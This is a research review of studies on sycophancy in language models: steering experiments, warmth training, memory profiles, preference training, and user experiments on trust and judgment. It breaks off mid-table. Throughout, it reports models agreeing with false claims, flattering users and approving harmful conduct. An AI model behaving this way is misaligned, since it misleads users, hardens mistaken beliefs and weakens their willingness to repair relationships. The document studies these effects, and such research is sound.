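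The directions might be distinct but have no effect on what the model writes, so the researchers added each one to the model's activations while it was answering, a technique known as steering. Steering Qwen3-30B along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the more affected of the other two behaviours changed by 1.0. The separation was less clean in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, where steering along the praise direction changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points and that of another behaviour by 7.9.

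These results suggest that a developer could remove flattery from a model without making it less likely to confirm users' mistakes. But sycophantic agreement in this design always meant agreeing with a false claim, and genuine agreement with a true one, so the difference between their directions may partly reflect how the model represents truth. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

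The separation was also weaker in longer conversations in which users kept pressing a false belief. Steering toward sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for steering toward genuine agreement. But the effects on the number of times the model changed its position were closer, with increases of 0.14 for sycophantic agreement and 0.10 for genuine agreement. The experiments did not cover copied style, so we can't conclude from them whether style and stance mirroring also have separate mechanisms.

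### Does a warmer tone bring more agreement?

Developers can change a model's tone by training it on rewritten replies. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, did this with five models, including GPT-4o. They told GPT-4o to make 3,667 replies from real conversations warmer without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained each model on the new replies and compared it with its original version on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

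Training for warmth raised the error rate by about 7 percentage points on questions where the user stated no belief. When the user stated a false belief ("What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."), the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. About 7 of those points are probably the same general loss of accuracy, so the remaining 4 or so are a better estimate of the added sycophancy.

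When the user expressed sadness in a question, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points, although the facts were the same. Anger and happiness did not widen it significantly. A warm model is thus most likely to get the substance wrong when the user is sad, which is the danger for the frightened patient.

A control experiment makes it unlikely that the extra training alone caused the increase in errors. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, and those models' error rates ended up between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm also increased errors, but the increase was smaller and less consistent.

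However, the training changed more than tone, because the researchers defined warm language to include validation as well as empathy and informality. Validating a user's feelings is close to validating their beliefs, and a model could easily learn both from the same examples. The experiment shows that one common way of making a model warm also makes it more sycophantic, but not that a friendly tone must have this effect. The researchers suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement.

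The models were also warm with everyone instead of mirroring each user's style, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot that copies a user's bluntness will agree with that user more.

### What a model learns about its user

Most tests of sycophancy use a single message with no earlier conversation. Jain and colleagues instead collected two weeks of ordinary conversations between 38 American college students and GPT-4.1 Mini, with an average of 90 queries per student. They then gave these histories to several models and asked new questions.

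The test for approval of conduct used ten adapted conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the storyteller to be in the wrong. Each ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic only if it never suggested that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o scored the replies and agreed with the majority of three human raters on 81.5% of a sample.

Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's full conversations, and with a memory profile, which is a summary of the student that a model extracted from those conversations. The changes are in percentage points.

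| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

With a memory profile, Gemini would therefore go from excusing the user in about three out of ten cases to three out of four. A profile summarises what someone is like and discards most of their wording. In three models, profiles raised agreement more than full conversations did, so models don't seem to need many examples of a user's writing style to become more sycophantic toward them.

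Jain and colleagues suspect that the profile's effect came largely from the accompanying instruction to personalize the answer. A model's understanding of a student's personality did not significantly affect its approval of the student's conduct. Some models also became more agreeable after synthetic conversations that contained nothing about the user, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini. A long conversation may make a model less likely to criticise, regardless of the content. The Llama results are less reliable than the others because the model produced nonsense with 38% of the students' histories, and the researchers excluded those cases.

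In a larger experiment, the content of the profile mattered more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each designed to tempt a model into agreeing, and tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the matching user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points. A profile of a different user made little difference, and a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding lowered agreement by 1.5 points. The matching profile raised agreement in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini.

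The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. Personal conversation also raised agreement slightly, even when it came from a different invented user. Real profiles may have smaller effects, since the researchers wrote each message to suit the user in the matching profile.

Jain and colleagues tested viewpoint mirroring separately. They had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini propose a policy on each of ten political topics, such as immigration and healthcare, with and without access to a student's conversations. The students rated how close each answer was to their own views, from 1 to 4. On average, the conversations made no significant difference to the ratings.

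Answers did move toward a student's views when the model could infer them. The students also rated how accurately each model had described their politics. When they rated the description very accurate, answers were about 0.4 points closer to their views for Claude and 0.24 points closer for GPT-4.1 Mini than when the model made no guess. This is expected, since a model can't mirror an opinion it hasn't detected. But students who gave generous ratings would tend to score both the description and the answers highly, which could account for part of the link.

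It is also debatable whether this is sycophancy. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that people will disagree about when a model reflects a user's viewpoint too much. A conservative student may find a market-based healthcare proposal more useful than one they would never support, but a model that only offered market-based ones would keep them from learning about the alternatives.

### Shared values in real conversations

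Anthropic has measured how often Claude expresses the same values as its users. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used Claude models to analyse 308,210 conversations from one week in February 2025, after filtering out mainly factual ones. The models gave short labels, such as "authenticity" or "efficiency", to the values that the user and Claude expressed, and counted a value as mirrored if the same label appeared for both.

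When users expressed a value, Claude mirrored a value in 20.1% of cases where it supported them, 15.3% where it redirected them toward another perspective, and 1.2% where it strongly resisted. The last figure is low partly because the researchers defined strong resistance as promoting opposing values or refusing a request.

Many of these matches are probably harmless. When someone asks for a clear summary and Claude gives one, both have expressed the value of clarity, which few people would call an opinion. Some matches also arise by chance, since Claude expressed clarity in 16.6% of all the conversations. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the mirroring is appropriate or sycophantic. To find out, they would have to compare Claude's answers to the same request from users with different values.

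### Why training on approval might produce agreement

In preference training, a stage of instruction tuning, raters usually choose between two replies to the same message, and the model learns to write replies like the ones they chose. If raters prefer to hear that they are right, they will more often choose replies that agree with the user. A user's message often reveals their opinion, so the model can learn to detect and endorse it, even if nobody intends this.

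In the best-known public case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the company reversed this change to the chatbot's personality over concerns about increased sycophancy. The episode shows that a developer can release a noticeably more sycophantic model to the public, but we can't tell from the withdrawal alone which part of the training was responsible.

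Early research gave mixed evidence on whether training on human feedback causes sycophancy. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' opinions, and that training on human feedback neither increased nor reduced this, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026). In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants, and found that people, and the models that developers train to predict people's preferences, often chose well-written sycophantic replies. Their work led to the usual explanation that models become sycophantic because training rewards them for winning people's approval.

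People have a fairly weak preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of people's choices between replies. In one that Anthropic released, people chose the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries designed to capture diverse values.

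The gap was often largest where the user was right, so raters may mostly have been rewarding correct answers. A model could still learn from these cases to agree with users in general. Some raters also rewarded unwarranted agreement. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but slightly negative in Community Alignment. Whether approval encourages sycophancy therefore depends on who gives it and what the developer asks them to judge.

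Yang and colleagues tested the explanation by measuring three small open models after each stage of training. The table gives the models' scores on the opinion test from Perez and colleagues, where 50% is neutral.

| Model | Pretrained | After example replies | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
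| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

All three models favoured the user's opinion before preference training, perhaps because a text that opens with an opinion usually continues in agreement with it. In all three, most of the later increase came during other training stages, although preference training added 7.2 points in Tülu 3. OLMo 3 had its largest increase in a final stage that rewards correct answers to checkable problems. Across this and two other sycophancy tests, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

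This is good evidence that preference training isn't the main source of sycophancy in these models. But other AI models, already trained on human preferences, wrote many of the example replies. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the influence of human approval could have entered the examples this way.

The answer may also differ between kinds of sycophancy. Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions and compared a suggestion made before the answer ("I think the answer is B") with an objection made after it. Pretrained models already moved toward suggestions, and more so when they came from a professor than from an unreliable person. But they largely kept their answers when the user only said, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every model with further training gave in to this objection more often than its pretrained version.

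Yao and colleagues also show why studies that count changed answers can disagree. A model switches to the user's suggestion only if the suggestion outweighs its initial confidence. Suppose a suggestion raises the odds of the user's answer fivefold in two models. A model that favoured its own answer by 8 to 1 will keep it, while one that favoured its own by 2 to 1 will switch. The less confident model looks more sycophantic, although the user influenced both equally.

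In Parikh's results from open models, preference training sometimes plays a larger role. In OLMo 3.1 32B, saying "I've settled on Luna" raised agreement by 19 points before preference training and by 42 points after. The extra agreement with tentative users appeared only after pretraining in all four model families Parikh tested.

Approval can also come from AI models, which developers increasingly use to judge replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. For supportiveness, Claude wrote that the judge should reward replies that "validate" the user's views. The team then trained a small Llama model with each set of instructions. On average, 39.9% of its replies showed inappropriate agreement, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite value. The researchers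 had picked values likely to increase agreement, and among values picked at random, some increased it and others reduced it.

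## Experiments that vary agreement separately from tone and personality

People who compare replies to train language models show only a weak preference for agreement, but they read finished replies rather than take part in the conversation. In two experiments, people talked with a chatbot, and the researchers varied whether it agreed with them separately from how it spoke. Eder and colleagues varied opinion and personality independently. Sun and Wang (2026) did the same with agreement and praise in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*.

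### Shared opinion and shared personality

*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, the final version of a study by Eder and colleagues, used GPT-5 and five topics, including space exploration, higher taxes on the rich and limits on hate speech. Each of the 1,000 participants first rated four statements about one topic, which gave an opinion score from −2 (against) to 2 (in favour). The model then argued for or against the proposal in an extroverted or introverted manner, with its position and manner both assigned at random.

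The researchers compared the two kinds of match in one regression, which estimates the contribution of each while holding the other constant. A standardized coefficient of 0.2 means that when the match rises by one standard deviation, the rating rises by 0.2 standard deviations.

| Rating of the model | Shared opinion | Shared personality |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | 0.218 | −0.069 |
| **Competence** | 0.19 | −0.06 |
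| **Satisfaction** | 0.156 | −0.045 |

Shared opinion predicted higher ratings on all three, but shared personality did not. With the affirmative model, the trust of someone a point in favour of the proposal would be about 0.58 points higher, on a five-point scale, than that of someone a point against it. With the critical model, the opponent's trust would be about 0.48 points higher. (The paper labels the figures behind this calculation as correlations, but they match the slopes in its regression table.) Both gaps are around half a standard deviation, which is a lot for a chat of five minutes or less. Still, the participant's opinion and the model's position together explained only about 5% of the variation in trust.

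Participants also found a model warmer when it shared their opinion, although the instructions about its manner were the same. They may have felt kindly toward a model that agreed with them, or its replies may really have been warmer. In a transcript from the study, an extroverted model that agreed with its user began most replies with a word such as "Exactly" or "Absolutely". An introverted model that disagreed with another user tended to concede a point and then object. These two models also differed in personality, but they illustrate why an experimenter can't change a model's opinion while holding its friendliness completely constant, since agreeing with someone is itself friendly.

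### Agreement or the absence of disagreement

Every model in this experiment took a side, so the results can't show whether agreement raises trust or disagreement lowers it, compared with a neutral model. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that active affirmation and active challenge may each have separate effects. To isolate the effect of affirmation, it compares an affirming model with a neutral one, and some of its studies add a challenging model.

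A smaller experiment suggests that the penalty for disagreement matters more. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), about 80 people talked to a chatbot that reinforced their view, opposed it or gave a balanced account. Average trust was 5.49 for the balanced chatbot, 5.17 for the reinforcing one and 4.56 for the opposing one, which scored significantly lower than either of the others.

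If Eder's participants reacted the same way, much of the effect of shared opinion was a penalty for being contradicted. Developers would then not need to make a model agree with everyone for it to be trusted. But participants in the smaller study also complained that the opposing chatbot seemed rigid and inconsistent, and a chatbot that must object to everything will sometimes argue badly. If a chatbot disagreed only when it had a good reason, people might trust it.

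### Why introverts did not trust an introverted model

Introverts trusted the introverted model less than extroverts did, but the two groups trusted the extroverted model about equally. The regression predicts that someone one point toward the introverted end of the scale would rate their trust in the extroverted model at 3.47 and in the introverted model at 3.17. Someone one point toward the extroverted end would rate them at 3.39 and 3.56, so each person would trust the model with the opposite personality slightly more.

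Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts find it hard to keep a conversation going with a reserved partner and prefer one that takes the lead. This idea, called complementarity, has some support in research on people. If they are right, introverts should also take fewer turns with the introverted model. Participants as a whole did take fewer turns with it (5.68 against 6.25), but the researchers found no significant link between the number of turns and whether the personalities matched. The turn counts therefore don't support this explanation, though introverts might have kept talking and enjoyed it less.

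The introverted model may also have been a poor match for introverts. On a personality test scored from 1 to 5, the extroverted model got 5.00 for extroversion and the introverted one 1.27. Most people fall near the middle, so the introverted model was much more withdrawn than a mildly introverted participant. The instructions also made the extroverted model more agreeable, conscientious and open-minded than the introverted one, and less prone to negative emotion. The introverted model was somewhat colder and gloomier as well as quieter, and participants rated it as less warm (3.03 against 3.42). A kind, cheerful introvert would not recognise themselves in it. These differences could explain why introverts gained nothing from the match, but not why extroverts liked the introverted model more than introverts did.

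These results only partly conflict with those of Castiello and colleagues, whose participants felt closer to a model with their own personality. In their experiment on extroversion, introverts did not favour the introverted model either. The results differ for extroverts, who felt closer to the extroverted model in that experiment but did not trust it more in Eder's.

Differences in the studies' measures and tasks could account for this. Castiello and colleagues measured affiliation, which includes feeling similar to the model, while Eder and colleagues measured trust, competence and satisfaction. An extrovert could enjoy talking to a lively chatbot without finding it any more reliable. Castiello's participants also had to decide whether they would get along with the chatbot if it were a real person, and the model wrote as if to a friend. Eder's participants debated a public issue with a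 model that had a position to defend, so they probably paid more attention to its arguments than to whether they enjoyed its company.

The number of traits matched may also matter. Castiello's clearest result came from matching all five major traits, which changes far more of a model's writing than matching extroversion alone. In a later exploratory analysis, agreeable and extroverted participants most strongly preferred the model with their own profile, which fits the suspicion that people liked the matched model partly because it was nicer.

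Finally, Castiello and colleagues used a crossover design, in which each person talks to both versions. This controls for some raters being more generous than others, so it can detect smaller effects. But people who meet both personalities may notice a contrast they would miss if they met only one. Eder's participants each talked to one model, as most chatbot users do. No study has changed these features one at a time, so we can't tell which matters most.

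### Convincing without changing minds

In Eder's experiment, the agreeing models seemed more persuasive but changed opinions less. The table shows the regression's predicted post-chat opinion scores for three starting points.

| Opinion before the chat | After the affirmative model | After the critical model |
|---|---|---|
| **1 (in favour)** | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| **0 (neutral)** | 0.19 | −0.21 |
| **−1 (against)** | −0.62 | −1.11 |

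The affirmative model did not change the supporter's position but moved the opponent's by 0.38 points. The critical model moved the supporter's position by 0.32 points and the opponent's by 0.11.

The simplest reason is that people who already agree have little room to move. Eder and colleagues doubt that this is the main explanation, because only 3% of participants had reached the end of the scale. But people can stop moving before they reach the end. The predictions for the affirmative model fit a rule in which each person moves about 19% of the way from their own position to a score of 1. An opponent at −1 is two points away and moves 0.38, a neutral person is one point away and moves 0.19, and a supporter at 1 doesn't move. The predictions for the critical model fit a move of about 10% of the way to −2. Under this rule, a model can move people more when it disagrees with them, without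 arguing any better, because they start further from the score they move toward.

Eder and colleagues suggest instead that models may be unusually persuasive when they disagree, and cite research in which conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. That could also be true, but these data can be explained without it.

The experiment may also exaggerate the difference. Answers to four questions contain some random error, so someone who happens to score high the first time will tend to score a little lower the second time, even if nothing happened in between, and someone who happens to score low will tend to score higher. This shift toward the middle, called regression to the mean, makes a disagreeing model look more influential and an agreeing model less so.

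Suppose that scores would have shrunk by 15% without any chat, so that a supporter at 1 answered 0.85 the second time. The affirmative model would then have raised this person's score by 0.15, to 1.00, and the critical model would have lowered it by 0.17, to 0.68. For an opponent at −1, the two effects would have been 0.23 and 0.26. The disagreeing model's advantage would have almost vanished. A shrinkage of 15% is plausible for such a short questionnaire, but the true figure is unknown because the experiment had no group that answered twice without chatting. The model's position did matter, because people who started with the same opinion ended 0.3 to 0.5 points apart depending on which model they were randomly assigned.

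*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) includes the missing control group, though it measured choices in 30 tasks rather than opinions on public issues. In an average conversation with an ordinary chatbot, 62.0% of the considerations it raised supported the choice the user was already leaning toward, yet the chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. When the researchers made it more sycophantic, the share rose to 77.3%, and the chatbot no longer had a significant effect on choices compared with the control group. This supports the idea that an agreeing model moves people little. But more than a fifth of the sycophantic version's considerations still did not support the user's leaning, and those may have offset the rest.

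The ratings of persuasiveness are easier to explain, because people tend to judge arguments partly by whether they accept the conclusion. Participants said whether the chatbot was persuasive, was convincing and argued compellingly. Someone who thinks the rich should pay more tax will probably find an argument for higher taxes compelling, and can truthfully say so without having changed their mind.

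People's opinion of a chatbot can also change without changing its effect on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found this for labels on a flattering chatbot. The researchers measured influence by asking participants, for example, whether their own behaviour in a conflict had been right. A user who has learned to see a chatbot as biased may still come away more sure of themselves.

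An opinion score can also miss some changes in a user's views. In the transcript with the agreeing model, the user began by saying that people should consider the consequences of what they post. After a series of approving replies and leading questions, the user ended by suggesting that closing down media sites might be the only way to stop hate messages. The questionnaire covered the general merits of limiting speech, so this person's score might hardly have moved. One transcript can't show how often this happens.

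### Agreement with and without praise

Sun and Wang studied 224 Americans who discussed self-driving cars with GPT-4o for about six minutes. They chose this topic because people in a pretest were almost evenly split on it. Both versions of the chatbot opened with a neutral overview and asked for the participant's view. The adaptive version then took the participant's side, giving supporters only the benefits and playing down concerns, and giving sceptics only the limitations and risks. The balanced version kept presenting both sides to everyone.

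Each version came in a complimentary and a neutral form. The complimentary form was warm and encouraging and used phrases such as "That's an excellent point!" The neutral form was professional and concise and avoided praise and emotion. Participants then rated the chatbot's authenticity, meaning how sincere it seemed, on a seven-point scale.

| | Took the participant's side | Stayed balanced |
|---|---|---|
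| **Complimentary** | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| **Neutral** | 4.09 | 3.71 |

On average, taking the participant's side had no significant effect on how authentic the chatbot seemed (p = .81). Agreement made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral chatbot seem more authentic. This interaction between agreement and manner was significant (p = .033) but small (partial η² = .02), accounting for about 2% of the variation in authenticity that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained.

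Sun and Wang explain the pattern with persuasion knowledge, people's awareness of the tactics others use to persuade them. A single friendly signal seldom makes anyone suspicious, and a chatbot that agrees in a matter-of-fact tone may seem to have been persuaded. When praise and agreement arrive together, the user starts to wonder about the chatbot's motives, and both signals begin to look strategic.

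Some participants' comments fit this account well. One participant using the neutral, agreeing chatbot did not attribute its agreement to its programming, and wrote, "I think I was making good points". Another, using the complimentary, agreeing one, called it "VERY disingenuous" and compared it to a yes-man. Sun and Wang counted 26 sceptical comments about that version. But they chose the quotations to illustrate themes, not to compare the groups, and reactions varied. One user of the same version found it warm and said its points "pleasantly countered" their own, although it was instructed to agree.

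If the account is right, flattery is more effective when it is less obvious. Users can discount a chatbot that gushes, but they may take agreement in a measured tone as independent confirmation that they are right.

### How firm is the result?

The experiment establishes less than the crossed pattern in the table suggests. The paper calls the difference between 4.03 and 3.55 significant, but its standard errors (about 0.2 for each average) imply that neither this difference nor the one between 4.09 and 3.71 would be significant by itself. The evidence supports the claim that agreement lowers authenticity more, or raises it less, when it comes with praise. It doesn't firmly show that agreement lowers authenticity with praise or raises it without praise. If the true interaction is as small as the estimate, a repeat with 224 people would detect it only a little more than half the time.

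The measure of authenticity also favours the account, because one of its three questions asks whether the chatbot "is pretending something just to please its users", which is close to a definition of sycophancy. A low score may mean only that people recognised flattery.

It is also unclear how much praise participants noticed. When they rated how complimentary, warm and polite the chatbot was, the complimentary version averaged 4.97 and the neutral version 4.81. A gap of 0.16 on a seven-point scale is a weak basis for a theory about suspicious praise. The rating may understate the difference because it included politeness, and a professional chatbot is polite too. Participants also reported a stronger sense of human contact with the complimentary version (4.10 against 3.56).

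The neutral version used concise, structured language, while the complimentary version was conversational, so the two differed in formality as well as praise. People may therefore distrust agreement from a chatty chatbot even if it doesn't praise them, perhaps because chattiness makes it seem less expert. Sun and Wang acknowledge this, and argue that real chatbots also tend to become more formal when they stop offering praise. That is a fair defence of the experiment's realism, but it doesn't show whether the praise or the conversational tone caused the distrust. The difference matters for style mirroring because a chatbot that copies a casual user will be chatty whether or not it flatters them.

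Other research partly supports the account. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire that divides perceived sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (fawning) and excitement. When people rated conversations with chatbots, they trusted a chatbot less if it seemed obsequious, but neither uncritical agreement nor sycophancy overall was consistently linked to trust. This fits the idea that people forgive agreement more readily than fawning. It doesn't show that the combination itself arouses suspicion, although raters may be less likely to call praise fawning if the chatbot has just contradicted the user.

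*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested replies that ranged from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Trust rose as replies went from critical to neutral or affirmative, then fell once they became sycophantic. But the replies varied along a single scale, so the fall could come from too much praise, too much agreement or both.

### From authenticity to trust

Sun and Wang's abstract states that agreement with praise reduced trust as well as authenticity. However, they report no direct comparison of trust among the four versions. The claim rests on mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step:

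indirect effect = effect of the chatbot's version on the step × link between the step and trust

The analysis covered three possible steps: authenticity, social presence (the sense of human contact), and reactance (the irritation and urge to resist that people feel when someone seems to be pressuring them). The balanced chatbot produced more reactance than the adaptive one (2.75 against 2.09, p = .004), although both scores are low.

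The table gives the estimated indirect effects, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect. The last row shows how much the complimentary manner changed the effect of agreement.

| Route to trust | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Intention to use it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement, through lower reactance** | 0.25 (0.08 to 0.42) | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.04) | 0.15 (0.05 to 0.28) |
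| **Praise, through social presence** | 0.16 (0.03 to 0.32) | 0.27 (0.06 to 0.50) | 0.17 (0.03 to 0.36) |
| **Praise combined with agreement, through authenticity** | −0.16 (−0.37 to −0.01) | −0.14 (−0.20 to −0.05) | −0.12 (−0.24 to −0.05) |

The paper reports that its hypothesis about reactance was supported for all three outcomes, but the interval for affective trust includes zero. The data are consistent with a narrower claim that people whom the chatbot irritated less found it more reliable and expert, but did not feel more cared for. This is plausible, since a chatbot can avoid annoying people without seeming to care about them.

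Two of the routes raise trust and the other lowers it, so the chatbot that complimented and agreed with users could have earned as much trust as any other version despite seeming less sincere. The average trust score for each version would show whether it did.

Mediation analysis also can't prove that reactance or authenticity changes trust. Sun and Wang randomly assigned the chatbot's version, so the first part of the formula is a fair comparison, but they didn't randomly assign how irritated participants felt or how sincere they found the chatbot. A person who was in a bad mood, or who thought the chatbot's information was poor, might report more irritation, less authenticity and less trust. Sun and Wang adjusted for people's existing attitudes to AI, their familiarity with it and their interest in the topic, which rules out only some of these possibilities.

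*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested tone more directly by varying a chatbot's warmth. It also varied how closely the chatbot fitted its answers to the user's context. Neither had a significant effect on emotional trust or on trust in the chatbot's competence. Warmth is not the same as praise, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a pleasant manner alone raises trust.

The reactance result also depends on what the adaptive chatbot was compared with. The other chatbot gave both sides and never opposed the participant outright, but it still irritated people slightly more than the adaptive one did. A chatbot that argued against them would presumably have irritated them more. The choice of comparison may explain why shared opinion had a clear effect in Eder's experiment, which compared agreement with opposition, while taking the user's side had no overall effect on authenticity in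 Sun and Wang's. Some participants were also undecided about self-driving cars, and the adaptive chatbot reinforced their mixed views. They had much the same conversation in either condition, which would shrink any difference between the two.

### A chatbot that changes its position

Of the two experiments, only Sun and Wang's includes a model that adapts. Eder's models held one position throughout, so a participant who met an agreeing model had no reason to think it was agreeing to please them. Sun and Wang's adaptive chatbot began with an even-handed overview and dropped half of it once the participant had stated a view, and an attentive user could notice the change. The loss of authenticity may therefore depend on the visible change of position. A complimentary chatbot that had shared the user's opinion from its first message might have seemed sincere.

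Most participants don't seem to have found the change striking. When asked whether the chatbot had adjusted its opinions to match theirs, they rated the adaptive version 4.58 out of 7 on average and the balanced version 4.01. Many apparently thought the balanced version had also adjusted somewhat, although it hadn't, perhaps because it acknowledged their points before giving the other side.

Participants' attitudes toward self-driving cars did not change significantly overall (p = .397). If a chatbot that adapts made supporters more enthusiastic and sceptics more doubtful, these changes would cancel out in the average. Sun and Wang therefore also counted the people whose initial attitude stayed the same or grew stronger. Their share was 72.9% for the neutral, agreeing chatbot and 67.9% for the complimentary, agreeing one, compared with 57.1% for the neutral, balanced chatbot and 60.4% for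 the complimentary, balanced one.

The order fits the idea that plain agreement best confirms people in their views. But the researchers report no significance test for these shares, and counting people who did not move as "reinforced" may exaggerate the effect. The average change they list beside the shares was smaller for the two agreeing versions (0.34 and 0.40) than for the balanced ones (0.45 each). The agreeing chatbots may mainly have kept people from reconsidering their views, which a balanced one sometimes led them to do.

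## What an agreeable model does to reliance and judgment

Several experiments have looked beyond ratings at what people decide or do after a chatbot agrees with them, such as whether they apologise to a friend or keep working from a mistaken idea.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models approved of a user's conduct. On requests for everyday advice, people approved 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher, apparently meaning 48 percentage points. The models also approved in 51% of 2,000 posts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They approved in 47% of statements about harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

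The 47% figure counts only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. A typical model took a clear position on 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so it explicitly approved of only about one in ten. That is less reckless than 47% suggests, but replies that take no position on harmful acts such as forgery aren't reassuring either.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts and read an AI-written reply that either approved of their conduct or sided with the Reddit users who had condemned it. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an approving or a critical chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how approval changed their answers on seven-point scales.

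| | Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, labelled human or AI (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief that they were in the right** | +2.07 (62%) | +1.55 (43%) | +1.03 (25%) |
| **Willingness to repair the relationship** | −1.34 (28%) | −1.04 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, approval also raised trust by 6 to 9% and the stated likelihood of returning by 13%. The messages participants wrote to the other person in the conflict are the closest measure of actual behaviour. After a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an approving one.

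None of the experiments had a neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. So part of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite rather than from approval making them less so. It is also unclear who was in the right in the third experiment. Someone who had behaved well but felt guilty would be correct to feel better afterwards.

The first experiment varied tone separately from approval. A warm, informal tone did not significantly affect whether participants thought they were right or wanted to make amends. But approval seems to have raised moral trust, the belief that the model has integrity, by about 0.6 points when the tone was neutral and by almost nothing when it was warm. This fits Sun and Wang's finding that agreement seems less authentic when it comes with praise.

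In the second experiment, participants trusted a reply less if they believed an AI had written it, but the reply influenced their judgment just as much.

### More certain, but no closer to the truth

Agreement can also harden political opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 people talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with the ordinary model, a version told to validate their views, or a version told to question them, while a control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes this experiment in more detail.

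Across the experiments, agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. People who had talked to an agreeable chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

The third experiment separated the effects of validation and one-sided facts. The facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A chatbot that stopped validating users but still gave them one-sided facts might therefore be less pleasant and almost as polarising.

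The ordinary chatbot in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* also raised many opposing considerations, which may explain why it did not entrench people's leanings. Most experts surveyed for that study had predicted that it would, according to the abstract that Human Progress quotes.

Selective evidence can mislead even a careful reasoner. Suppose you see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and have to guess the rule behind them. You suggest "even numbers that go up by two", and a chatbot offers 8, 10, 12 as another example. If it chose those numbers because they fit your guess, you can't learn from them whether a looser rule is correct.

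Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, express this with Bayes' rule:

p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

Here *h* is a possible rule, d₀ is the first set of numbers and d₁ is the second. Your new belief in a rule is proportional to your old belief multiplied by how probable the rule makes the new numbers. Repeated updating leads you toward the truth if the true rule produced the new numbers, but if the chatbot draws them from your own guess, you become surer of that guess whether or not it is right.

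Suppose the first numbers make "even numbers that go up by two" 60% likely and "any even numbers" 40% likely, and that users guess in those proportions. If the chatbot keeps giving each user examples of their own rule, everyone eventually becomes almost certain of their guess. But the group as a whole has learned nothing, because 60% still believe the first rule and 40% the second.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and GPT-5.1. Participants revised their guess about a rule over three rounds. The true rule was that all three numbers were even.

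| How the chatbot provided examples | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
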